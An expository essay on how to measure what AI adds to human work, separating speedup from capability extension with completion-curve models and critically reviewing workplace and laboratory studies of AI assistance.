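# Speedup and Capability Extension: Measuring What AI Adds to Human Work

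## Making work faster and making new work possible

Uplift is the difference between what a person or team achieves with access to AI and what they would achieve without it. One form is speedup, where AI reduces the time a person needs for a task they could already complete to the required standard. For example, a translator might finish a contract in two hours instead of five. The other form is capability extension, where AI makes a person more likely to ever complete a task they would otherwise almost never complete. For example, a shop owner who cannot program might get working stock-control software.

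In everyday speech, people conflate doing work faster with doing work that was previously impossible. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked software developers at Microsoft whether AI let them do anything at work that they could not do before. Of 331 usable answers, 45% described doing familiar work faster, which did not answer the question. Another 36.9% described work that had been out of reach or not worth the effort, and 12.4% described new work, such as directing AI agents. Specialists are not much more consistent. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some organizations use "uplift" for any gain in human performance from AI, others use it only for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another.

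### The completion curve

Suppose a large group of people start the same task, and someone records the share who have finished it to standard after each hour. Plotted against time, those shares form a completion curve. A simple formula for it is

p(t) = c(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here p(t) is the share finished after t hours, c is the share who would ever finish, and τ (the Greek letter tau) sets the pace. The curve starts at zero, climbs, and flattens out at c. After τ hours, 63% of the eventual finishers are done; after three times τ, 95% are. Speedup lowers τ. Capability extension raises c from somewhere near zero. (A rise in c from 0.90 to 0.95 is a gain in reliability, and where "almost never" stops is a matter of judgment.)

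Medical statisticians have long used a model of this kind, called the mixture cure model. Some cancer patients relapse and some never will, and a treatment may change how many relapse, how soon they do, or both. The model estimates the two effects separately. Cipriani, Fiocco and colleagues (2026) apply it to a bone cancer in *A Multiple Imputation Approach to Distinguish Curative From Life‐Prolonging Effects*. The patient who never relapses corresponds roughly to the worker who never finishes. Standard time-to-event models don't account for either, because they assume that everyone reaches the event given enough time. *Using mixture cure models to address algorithmic bias in diagnostic timing* explains this problem for autism diagnoses, which most children will never receive.

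The table applies the formula to an invented example with an expert, who has training and experience in the task, and a novice, who has no training in it. AI halves the expert's τ and leaves c unchanged. For the novice, AI changes c and leaves τ unchanged.

| Invented example | c | τ (hours) | Finished by 10 hours | Finished by 40 hours | Ever finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert without AI | 0.95 | 10 | 60% | 93% | 95% |
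| Expert with AI | 0.95 | 5 | 82% | 95% | 95% |
| Novice without AI | 0.02 | 40 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 2% |
| Novice with AI | 0.40 | 40 | 9% | 25% | 40% |

Real curves are more complicated than the formula. For example, nobody finishes a ten-hour task in five minutes, so the curve usually starts with a flat stretch that the formula leaves out. The arguments below require only that a curve have a pace and a ceiling.

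### What a deadline does to the result

Success rates at a single deadline can be misleading about whether AI makes people more able. With a ten-hour deadline, AI raises the expert's success rate from 60% to 82%, but only because the expert works faster. Experts eventually succeed 95% of the time with or without AI, and by 40 hours the gap is under two percentage points. The novice's ten-hour gain, from 0.4% to 9%, looks small beside the expert's 22 points, but AI raises the novice's eventual success rate from 2% to 40%.

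Speedup and extension are hardest to tell apart when the deadline is short. For times much smaller than τ, the formula reduces to roughly p(t) = (c/τ)t, so doubling c and halving τ produce the same curve, and no amount of data from that early period can separate them. Longer observation can, using the risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. In the expert's case, which is pure speedup, the risk ratio falls towards 1 as the deadline gets longer (1.37 at ten hours, 1.02 at forty), while in the novice's case, which is pure extension, it stays at 20.

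To judge whether a study has run long enough, users of cure models look for a plateau, a long stretch of follow-up after the last observed event. In the bone cancer that Cipriani and colleagues study, doctors consider more than 95% of patients cured if they have gone five years without a relapse. An AI trial that lasts an afternoon may well end before any plateau appears.

Psychologists ran into the same problem with examinations. A power test gives people enough time and scores whether their answers are right, while a speed test sets many easy items and scores how many they get through. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* points out that most real tests are a mixture. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018), in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, argue that a timed test measures ability only at a given speed, and that changing the time limit can change how the same people rank. They quote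 an old definition by the psychometrician L. L. Thurstone, who defined a person's ability as the difficulty at which that person has an even chance of success "in infinite time", an idea similar to c. A study with a deadline can still be useful. An employer who needs a report by Friday cares about p(Friday), and a trial with the same deadline measures that, though it doesn't show which of the two effects produced the result.

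One experiment shows how hard it can be to separate speedup from capability extension. In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides who gets AI, so the groups differ on average in nothing else. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 44 professional Java developers. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and a different task without it, so 22 people did each task with Copilot and 22 without. The easier task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. Everyone completed it, so the difference in average time, 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without, is purely speedup.

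The harder task was to get a user's permission and connect a desktop program to a Gmail inbox. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it, for a risk ratio of 2. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated trials, usually 95%, and a standard approximation puts it here at about 1.2 to 3.2. The effect on completion is therefore probably real, but it doesn't really meet the definition of capability extension above, since 45% is far from "almost never". It is also unclear whether c rose at all. The developers had two hours for both tasks together, and average completion time on this one fell from 62 minutes to 23, so some of the twelve who failed without Copilot might have succeeded with a few more hours.

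### Why time ratios break down

Researchers usually express speedup as the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If a person would never have finished without AI, there is no completion time to put in the numerator. *No cure for cure models* describes the convention in cure models of treating the time of an event that never happens as infinite. Under that convention, the person's speedup is also infinite and can't be meaningfully averaged with other people's results.

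*Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper by the developers of an AI agent of the same name, uses that convention in a questionnaire. The developers asked colleagues how long their own part of each finished task would have taken without AI, with scope, quality and other resources held fixed. Answers ranged from half an hour or less to more than eight hours, with ∞ as a further option. Of 455 tasks, 151 (33.2%) were marked ∞, and any average speedup for the project would have to exclude them. The figure deserves some caution because the answers are after-the-fact guesses by people working on the product, and all the ∞ answers came from 27 of the 56 participants.

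A median completion time can be measured when a few people never finish, but not when half or more never do. In a comparison of programming tools, *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), nine of the 18 people using Copilot failed to reproduce a target program, so the median time for that group could only be estimated. Six of the nine gave up before the 30-minute limit, so a longer session might not have helped them. Novices in the invented example have no median time even with AI, because only 40% of them ever finish.

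Dropping the non-finishers and timing everyone else can hide what AI adds. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt a task without AI and another 1,000 attempt it with AI. Given enough time, 20 finish without AI and 400 finish with it, and the finishers in both groups take 40 hours on average. Comparing only their times would show no effect from AI. The measured effect could even be negative if AI helps slower people finish who would otherwise have dropped out.

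*The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025) works around this bias by comparing times only on the one task that every student completed, which took 34.9% less time with Copilot. It reports progress on features separately, by counting the tests that the students' code passed. The same bias can affect measurements of AI that use human completion times as the standard. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, rates the length of a software task by how long skilled humans take to complete it, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) counts only successful attempts. Excluding failures was reasonable because many came from boredom or missing expertise, but the paper acknowledges that it makes tasks look shorter than they are.

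### Four choices that decide what a trial can detect

Researchers largely determine whether a study measures speedup or capability extension before it begins, when they choose the participants, the task, the outcome and the comparator (what the group without AI may use instead). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template sentence for reporting results, with slots for these four choices and the study period, and suggests that a claim that doesn't fit the template probably goes beyond the evidence.

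The participants and the task together determine c without AI. If nearly everyone can already do the job, c is close to 1 and has little room to rise. Most of the evidence on AI and productivity seems to come from cases roughly like this. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) review the experiments and find gains of about 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments, but over 70% of the experimental studies use simple, well-defined tasks. Gains of that size are worth having, but they provide very little evidence about whether AI lets people do things they couldn't do before. Skill compression, in which AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers, can also be entirely speedup if the weaker workers could already do the job, only more slowly.

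When novices attempt a very hard task, so few finish that even a long trial can leave it unclear whether AI helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a risk ratio of 0.79 with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with both a large harm and a large benefit. One remedy is to measure success at several points along a procedure instead of recording only whether people finish, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends.

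The outcome can be time, quality or completion, and the verdict may depend on which. Mousavi and colleagues also checked whether the code was secure, having warned the developers that they would. None of it was fully secure, with Copilot or without. So if "finished" means working code, Copilot doubled the success rate on the hard task; if it means working and secure code, nobody in either group finished, and there is no effect to report. Time without quality has a similar weakness. The trial in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had five people reproduce the computations behind 20 scientific papers, and they were quicker with an AI agent, but there was no answer key to show whether the reproductions were right. Speedup requires the same standard on both sides, so a time saving of unknown quality is only a candidate for it. (The five participants were also coauthors of the paper, which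 doesn't help.)

### "Could not otherwise" compared with what?

Any claim of capability extension depends most on the comparator, meaning what the person could have used instead of AI, and this is the easiest part to overlook. "She could not have done it without AI" leaves out what else she was allowed to try. Safety tests usually use the internet as the comparator. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), for example, measures how much a model helps non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks compared with existing public tools, meaning internet access.

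It has become hard to keep a control group from using AI, because search engines now put AI answers into their results and participants can consult a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such evaluations, lists both problems and notes that some researchers restrict the control group to "2023 level online resources" to keep AI out. If the control group uses AI anyway, it does better than it would have without it, and the measured uplift shrinks.

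Outside the laboratory, people who lack a skill can do more than use a search engine. They can also learn the skill or find someone who has it. The Microsoft developers often described these routes. One had done little front-end work for lack of time to learn the tools. Another had been "fully dependent on others with skills in SQL, data science, etc." for data analysis. AI is a capability extension for the second developer, but the team already had colleagues who could do the analysis, so its benefit is closer to saving time and needing fewer favors.

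For the invented novice, whether AI appears to make work faster or make new work possible depends on what the comparison group may do and how long both groups have. Compared with the internet alone, AI raises c from 0.02 to 0.40. If the comparison group instead studied the subject for a year first, and 60% of them then completed the task, the group with AI would be ahead for the whole first year and fall behind some time after it. Over a month, AI would have made the task possible. Over ten years, it would mainly have let some people finish sooner, which looks like speedup, but fewer would finish than would have after studying. If the comparison group may hire the expert from the table, 95% get the job done, and AI saves the expert's fee.

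What people could have done without AI also differs from what they would have done. Of the answers in Choudhuri and colleagues, 24.2% concerned work for which the developer had lacked the skill, knowledge or capacity, and 12.7% concerned work the developer could have done but had never started. One developer used AI to automate tedious web updates in an hour. Writing the script unaided would have taken perhaps 30 hours, and doing the updates by hand 80. This counts as a thirtyfold speedup over writing the script unaided, even though nobody would have done the work without AI. Separate measures of uplift exist for tasks like this.

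## Customer support agents: AI narrows the gap between weak and strong workers

The best-known workplace study of generative AI, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer support agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large business software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. The company gave some agents an assistant based on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. The study has data on 1,636 agents from after they got it. During each chat, the assistant privately suggested replies to the agent, who could ignore them. Its developer had trained it on past support chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

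Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more customer problems per hour, and most of the gain went to weaker and newer agents. (The 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues had slightly different figures, 14% overall and 34% for novice and low-skilled workers.)

Apart from a pilot with about 50 workers, the company didn't hand out the assistant by lottery. Two trainers ran small onboarding sessions and the budget was limited, so agents on the same team got access in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how an agent's results changed on getting the assistant with how other agents' results changed over the same months. In simplified form, their model is

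performance of agent i in month t = month effect + agent effect + tenure effect + β × (1 if the agent has AI, otherwise 0) + noise

where β is the effect of AI. The agent effect matters because the agents who got the assistant were already stronger. They had resolved 2.0 problems an hour before getting it, compared with 1.7 for agents who never did. Without the agent and tenure effects, the model puts the gain at 23.9%; with them, it falls to 15.2%. The method still assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without AI.

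### Mostly speedup

Problems resolved per hour equal chats per hour times the share of chats resolved. Before AI, agents handled about 2.4 chats an hour and resolved 82% of them. The assistant raised chats per hour by 15%, because chats became 3.7 minutes shorter on average and agents handled more of them at once. The share resolved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change and, even if real, accounts for only about a tenth of the gain. The rest of the gain is speedup among people who could already do the job. This split isn't completely settled, because an alternative analysis, meant to correct for managers choosing whom to train, found a larger and statistically significant rise in the share resolved.

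The weakest fifth of agents resolved 0.5 more problems per hour with AI, a 36% increase. The strongest fifth had no significant change in speed, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Newer agents also gained more, from 0.7 problems per hour in their first month to nothing after more than a year. For the newest agents, AI also raised the share of problems resolved. This is closer to capability extension, since some customers got an answer that their agent would otherwise not have found. But new agents already resolved about 1.8 problems an hour without AI, so they were not workers who could almost never do the task alone.

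An agent who gets stuck can also ask a supervisor, so AI may be replacing some help from colleagues. Customers asked to speak to a manager in about 6% of chats before AI, and the assistant reduced such requests by almost a quarter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on how many chats a manager actually took over.

AI helped new agents reach ordinary competence sooner and then exceed it, at least over the months observed. Agents without the assistant took eight to ten months to reach about 2.5 resolved problems per hour. Agents who had it from the start reached that rate in two months and passed 3 per hour after five months. The assistant also helped more where an agent lacked practice, cutting chat time by 15% on the topics that agent saw least often and by 10% on the most familiar ones.

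### How a narrower gap can mislead

It is risky to infer from skill compression that AI makes weaker workers more like stronger ones, as an older experiment shows. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two short writing tasks from their own occupations in early 2023, such as press releases and delicate emails. Half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT on the second task. It ran on GPT-3.5, which is now many generations old. Access reduced the average time from 27 minutes to about 16 and raised quality by 0.45 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are; in a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people score within one of the average.) People with low grades on the first task improved their grades and saved time, while people with high grades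 only saved time.

A ceiling on the score may explain some of that pattern. Graders used a scale from 1 to 7, so a writer who earned a 6 on the first task could gain at most one point, while a writer who earned a 3 could gain four. Even if AI helped both equally, their grades would still converge. The main measure in the customer support study, problems resolved per hour, has no such cap in principle, but another measure, the share of chats resolved, can't exceed 100%.

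Regression to the mean is a subtler problem. Any single score reflects both skill and luck, and a group selected for low scores contains many people who were unlucky that day. On the next task their luck is average, so they improve with no help at all. If r is the correlation between scores on two occasions, and scores are in standard deviations from the average, then

expected second score = r × first score

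Among Noy and Zhang's participants without ChatGPT, the correlation between scores on the first and second tasks was 0.41. A person one standard deviation below average on the first task would therefore be, on average, only 0.41 standard deviations below on the second, even if nobody's skill had changed. Someone who looked only at the ChatGPT group would credit AI with all of this catching up. Noy and Zhang made the proper comparison, with the control group, and found that the correlation fell to 0.14 with ChatGPT, so about two thirds of the persistent inequality disappeared.

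Brynjolfsson and colleagues also sorted agents by past performance and checked for the same problem. Regression to the mean alone would have lowered the best agents' output after the rollout, but average output rose in all three skill groups. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though a general rise could still hide some regression. Grouping agents by tenure gives the same pattern, and this is more convincing evidence because luck doesn't affect months on the job as it does a performance score.

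AI output can also replace the worker's own writing. In Noy and Zhang's ChatGPT group, 33% of participants reported submitting the chatbot's first answer unedited. Another 53% reported editing it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, and longer editing didn't lead to better grades. Participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output. If two people submit nearly the same machine-written text, their grades will be close whatever their abilities. This may not matter to an employer who only needs the press release, but the narrower gap then mostly reflects ChatGPT's writing rather than the workers' skill. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this "passive pasting" and suggest it points to automation rather than learning.

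Pasting probably explains less of the customer support result, since agents followed only 38% of the assistant's suggestions on average. Weaker agents did start to write more like stronger ones, with average similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning. Agents may have learned better phrasing, or more of their messages may have contained the assistant's phrases.

### Comparing education groups

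People in the same job have usually passed through the same hiring process, so they differ less than people in general. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina without going through a firm. They counted people as less educated if they had never started a degree after high school or had finished less than half of one. Each participant answered an email from a fictional boss about a struggling business, using a short report with text, a table and a figure. A randomly chosen half could also use an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that already had the report.

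Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, both groups improved, but the less educated group improved more (by 1.242 against 0.834), which reduced the gap to 0.139. On these figures, AI closed about three quarters of the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from roughly zero to 0.31, so between none and more than half of the original gap may remain. Less educated people with AI also clearly outperformed more educated people without it.

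Grouping by education avoids regression to the mean, because nobody landed in the lower group through one bad score. A ceiling had some effect. About 13% of less educated and 21% of more educated participants with AI scored at the very top of the scale, so AI's benefit to the second group may be slightly understated. The ceiling matters more for one component of the score, whether people identified the root cause of the problem:

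| Identified the root cause | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 49.5% | 84.1% |
| More educated | 64.7% | 88.1% |
| Gap in percentage points | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Ratio of the odds | 1.9 | 1.4 |

In percentage points, AI closes about three quarters of this gap too. But two rates near 100% can't be far apart in percentage points, so statisticians often compare odds instead (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). On the logarithmic scale they normally use for odds, AI still narrows the gap, but by a little under half.

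About half of the less educated participants found the root cause unaided, so even a rise to 84% isn't capability extension as defined earlier. The two groups' speeds didn't converge either. AI saved the less educated about one minute out of eleven and the more educated about a minute and a half, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Pasting was common here as well, with 64% of the participants who used the assistant pasting its full text into their answer. The less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to do so. The more educated gave somewhat more detailed instructions and more often mixed the assistant's text with their own writing. Cruces and colleagues think these differences help explain why some of the gap remained, but they can't show causation because they didn't assign people to different ways of using AI.

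### Taking the AI away

While people use AI, their results reflect both their own skill and the tool. Researchers can separate the two by taking the tool away and comparing these people with a control group that did the same work without it. If the former AI users do no better than the control group, their improvement depended on the tool. If they do better, they have learned something. They may also do worse if they relied on AI and missed practice that the control group got.

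Cruces and colleagues included such a test right after the main task, when everyone had to explain the root cause again and answer two multiple-choice questions without AI. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than their control group. The more educated gained 0.071, which could be chance. These gains are small compared with those on the main task, and the education gap largely reopened. It was 0.300 standard deviations without earlier access to AI and 0.200 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

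Most of the gain seems to have depended on having the assistant, and the part that remained without it may not be a skill either. The questions came within minutes and concerned the same business, so a participant could do well by remembering the assistant's diagnosis. For this reason, Cruces and colleagues call the effect "carry over" rather than learning. A stronger test would set a new problem that needs the same skill, preferably weeks later.

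Some participants retained much more than others. Cruces and colleagues took the people who had asked the assistant for help with most of the task and split them by how long they spent on it. The slower and faster groups did about equally well on the task itself, but without AI the slower group scored 0.732 and the faster group 0.065. This is consistent with people learning from AI when they work through its answers, but people who take their time may also be more motivated or remember more in general.

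Software failures provided a similar test in customer support, when the assistant went down for minutes or hours and agents had to handle new customers without it. During these outages, agents who had already had the assistant for some time still finished chats 15–25% faster than before they first got it. They were little faster in an outage one month after adoption, but clearly faster after three months of use. Agents who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the start kept the gain, while those who had mostly ignored them showed none.

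This comes closer to evidence of learning, because the customers were new and the agents had used the tool for months. But the outage data cover only how long chats lasted, so an agent who rushed and left more problems unsolved would look just as good. Outages were also rare, which makes the estimates noisy, and the chats during them may have been unusual. The time saving was larger during outages than the 10–15% when the assistant was working. It would be odd for agents to save more time without the assistant they had learned from than with it, so noise or easier chats seem more likely explanations.

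### When stronger users gain more

Not every experiment finds that AI narrows the gap. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, some of whom got a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp while the control group got a standard business guide. Over the next two months, the adviser had no detectable average effect on an index of revenue and profit. It lowered results by nearly 10% for owners whose businesses had performed below the median beforehand and raised them by about 15% for those above it, though the gain is less certain than the loss.

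The explanation changed between versions of the paper. The 2024 draft suggested that weaker owners had asked about harder problems. The version in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds that owners differed in which advice they chose to carry out, and that neither their questions nor the advice itself appears to account for the uneven results.

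*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 179 students, mostly in engineering, spent three days teaching themselves how large language models work. Some could use only ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except language models. On the exam afterwards, which allowed one page of notes, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the others 48%. The benefit didn't vary detectably with students' grades or prior knowledge, but it was larger for students who were good at prompting AI and checking its answers, a skill Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence.

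Equal gains for strong and weak students leave the gap between them unchanged, so Anand and Idan's result doesn't justify their conclusion that AI compressed inequality along conventional academic lines. The finding about AI skill is also uncertain, because Anand and Idan list AI skill among the things students assessed for themselves but later write that the researchers inferred it from behavior and never asked students to assess it. Twenty students left the group without ChatGPT and nine left the group with it, and the analysis covers only those who stayed. This would understate the benefit of ChatGPT if the 20 were mostly weak students and exaggerate it if they were mostly strong.

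The five studies differ in so many ways that their results don't directly contradict one another.

| Study | Who counted as weak | How AI output became a result | Outcome | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Agents with low past performance or short tenure | Agents accepted or ignored suggested replies | Problems resolved per hour | Weak and new agents |
| Noy and Zhang | Writers with a low first grade | Most submitted ChatGPT's text with little editing | Grade and time | Weak writers on grades, neither on time |
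| Cruces and colleagues | People with less schooling | Most pasted in the assistant's text | Grade for an email | Less educated people |
| Otis and colleagues | Owners of weaker businesses | Owners chose advice and carried it out | Revenue and profit | Owners of stronger businesses |
| Anand and Idan | Students with low AI skill | Students studied, then sat an exam | Exam score | Students with high AI skill |

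Whether AI narrows the gap probably depends most on how much of the work it can finish. A suggested reply or a drafted email is nearly the final product, so a weak worker who uses it gets most of the benefit. Advice helps a shop owner only if the owner picks the right parts and acts on them, and picking well is presumably part of what made the stronger businesses strong. Students tested on language models likewise have to understand the material themselves. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find a similar divide across the wider literature, where novices tend to gain more on simple tasks but the evidence on complex tasks is mixed.

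The tools also differ in how much skill they require. The support assistant offered suggestions unprompted, based on what the company's best agents had written in similar chats, while students using ChatGPT had to work out what to ask. Anand and Idan gave some beginners a list of topics to study in a sensible order, and those beginners averaged 45%, against 38% for beginners with ChatGPT alone. Their scores were also less spread out, and the list seemed to help most where AI skill was low. The evidence is weak because the difference in averages misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it suggests that better guidance can replace some of the user's skill.

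"Weak" also means something different in each study. A new support agent may be excellent at using AI, and an engineering student with top grades may be poor at it. The same tool could therefore narrow the gap between education groups while widening the one between skilled and unskilled users of AI. Finding out which explanation is right would require varying one feature at a time, for example by giving the same people one task that lets them paste in an AI answer and another that doesn't.

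All of these studies also compare people doing the same kind of work. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that experiments with fixed tasks can't show much about inequality between occupations, or between junior and senior staff whose tasks differ. When a support agent catches up with a colleague, the gap narrows within one occupation. Measuring how AI affects wages and who can enter an occupation requires other evidence.

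## Consultants doing data science: work outside one's own field

Trials within one occupation leave AI little room to make new work possible, because the participants can already do the job. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from the spring of 2024 in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, tried tasks from another field, data science, which involves writing code and building statistical models. More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics.

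The study randomly chose which consultants could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, and gave them a short training in prompting it for technical problems. The control group got a training of the same length in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant drew two of three tasks and had 90 minutes for each. Of the 986 consultants in the initial sample, 487 submitted answers to both of their tasks, and the two groups dropped out at similar rates.

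- In the coding task, participants cleaned and combined two datasets in Python and identified the top five customers by average cost.
- In the statistics task, they looked for faults in a flawed plan for predicting who would take out a mortgage, interpreted plots and calculated probabilities.
- In the prediction task, they used old football results to work out how predictable each match was, by a method of their own choosing.

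BCG data scientists designed the tasks with researchers at OpenAI so that ChatGPT would be a useful guide but would give a wrong answer if it worked alone. Another 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI as a benchmark. In the table, their average is zero, and the consultants' scores are given in percentage points below it.

| Task | Score without ChatGPT | Score with ChatGPT | Minutes without | Minutes with |
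|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | 78 | 70 |
| Statistics | −32 | −12 | 63 | 66 |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | 68 | 54 |

ChatGPT raised scores on all three tasks. It also saved time on coding and prediction, while the small difference in time on statistics could be due to chance.

### How close this comes to capability extension

This is a more direct test of extension than a trial among support agents, because the consultants were so unlikely to succeed without AI. None of the 133 people in the control group who submitted the coding task found the right five customers, and only five of the 167 people with ChatGPT did. A difference that small could be due to chance. Wiles and colleagues had planned to use correct answers as the main measure, but there were so few that they switched to the share of ten steps that each person got right, weighted by difficulty. The table shows this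 score.

Measured by correct steps, ChatGPT took people most of the way from what they could do unaided to professional work, but 162 of its 167 users still handed in a wrong list. That would not help a client who needed the list, however many steps were right. The step score shows progress that a pass-or-fail measure would miss, but it is evidence of partial extension at best. Some people might have got further with a longer session, since the control group used 78 of its 90 minutes on average.

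The comparison with data scientists helps a manager decide whether to hand this work to consultants, because the 49-point gain on coding shows only that ChatGPT helped, not that the result is as good as a professional's. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the consultants with ChatGPT matched the data scientists on coding, but the evidence is weaker than that. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 points below the data scientists to 2 points above them, so a large gap remains possible. The data scientists also worked without AI. A firm could give them ChatGPT too, and the experiment doesn't show how far ahead they would then be.

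The benchmark is harder to interpret on the prediction task. Because several methods were valid, the score measured how close a consultant's answer came to the nearest answer from any data scientist. The benchmark is zero by construction because each data scientist's answer matches itself perfectly. Another competent data scientist using a different method might also have fallen short of it, so the 26-point gap probably overstates how far the consultants were from ordinary professional work.

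(All of the paper's authors had worked for, or taken payment from, BCG or OpenAI.)

### Where the help ran out

Consultants who had never coded gained the most on the coding task, about 55 points, and ended roughly 16 points below the data scientists. Those who could already code ended 5 points below. On prediction the pattern was reversed. Competent coders gained 27 points, while people who had never coded gained 9, which is statistically indistinguishable from nothing. (The difference between those two gains could itself be chance.)

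The instructions may explain this. For the coding task, participants got detailed rules for handling missing, duplicate and junk data, so an expert had already decided what to do, and ChatGPT mainly had to help turn the rules into Python. The prediction task left the choice of method open. ChatGPT helped somewhat with that choice, as consultants with AI were 15 percentage points more likely to select and properly apply machine-learning methods, according to BCG's (2024) press release on the experiment. But a person who has never built a model has little basis for choosing among the methods a chatbot proposes.

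The new ability also depended on continued access to ChatGPT. Everyone later answered five technical questions without it, and the group that had used it did no better overall. The differences ranged from 7.5 points worse to 4.9 points better.

### Near and distant outsiders

BCG's consultants were all outsiders to data science. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) compared outsiders whose usual work was nearer to or further from the same job, in an experiment at IG Group, a British financial trading company. Participants planned and then wrote an article for the company's website, a job its web analysts normally do. The near outsiders were marketing specialists, who knew the audience but didn't write articles, and the distant outsiders were software developers and data scientists. Access to the company's AI tools was assigned at random, and IG staff graded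 the results from 1 to 5. The grades come from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026), and the group sizes from Rand's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (2026).

| Group | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| 26 marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
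| 40 technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

With AI, everyone planned about equally well, and both groups of outsiders outscored the web analysts who had no AI. In writing, the marketing specialists caught up with the analysts and the technology specialists didn't. AI left the technology specialists' writing grade essentially unchanged. (The two articles disagree about whether 3.42 was their score with AI or without it, but the other figure is 3.38, so it hardly matters.)

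Rand reports that AI cut average writing time across participants from 87 minutes to 22. If the technology specialists saved a similar amount of time, AI greatly sped up their writing without improving its quality.

The table makes these results look more secure than they are. Only 12 web analysts took part. If they were split evenly, about six had AI, and a comparison that small can miss a substantial difference. It is also unclear whether any of this counts as capability extension. The technology specialists scored about 3.4 out of 5 without help, which seems too high for work they could almost never do. A pass mark, such as whether IG would have published the article, would have settled the question.

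Vendraminelli and colleagues conclude that AI bridges gaps in expertise better in planning than in execution. The BCG experiment suggests almost the opposite, because the largest gain came where an expert had supplied the plan and the consultant had to carry it out. My best guess is that feedback explains the difference.

Faulty code often crashes or produces an obviously odd table, so even a beginner knows to try again, but a weak article looks much like a finished one. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

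### Technical and commercial staff

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2025 working paper published in a journal in 2026, studies people from different professions who work on the same projects. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. Some worked in research and development (R&D) and others in commercial functions. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in a pair with someone from the other group, and with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.

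Without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-focused ones. With AI, both groups produced more balanced proposals. Expert evaluators rated the quality of each proposal without knowing who had used AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher.

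Writing a balanced proposal doesn't prove that someone can do the other profession's work. A marketer can describe a new diaper material without being able to develop it, and the experiment covered only the early stage, when ideas take shape. In IG's terms, that stage was closer to planning, where distant outsiders also did well.

An individual with AI did about as well as two colleagues without it, so AI seems to have replaced some of what a second colleague would have contributed. When a pair already had both kinds of expertise, adding AI produced a smaller gain that could be due to chance. For a company that already employs both professions, much of the benefit may therefore be needing fewer meetings, while an entrepreneur with no R&D department would gain access to expertise they didn't have.

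### When AI makes people worse at familiar work

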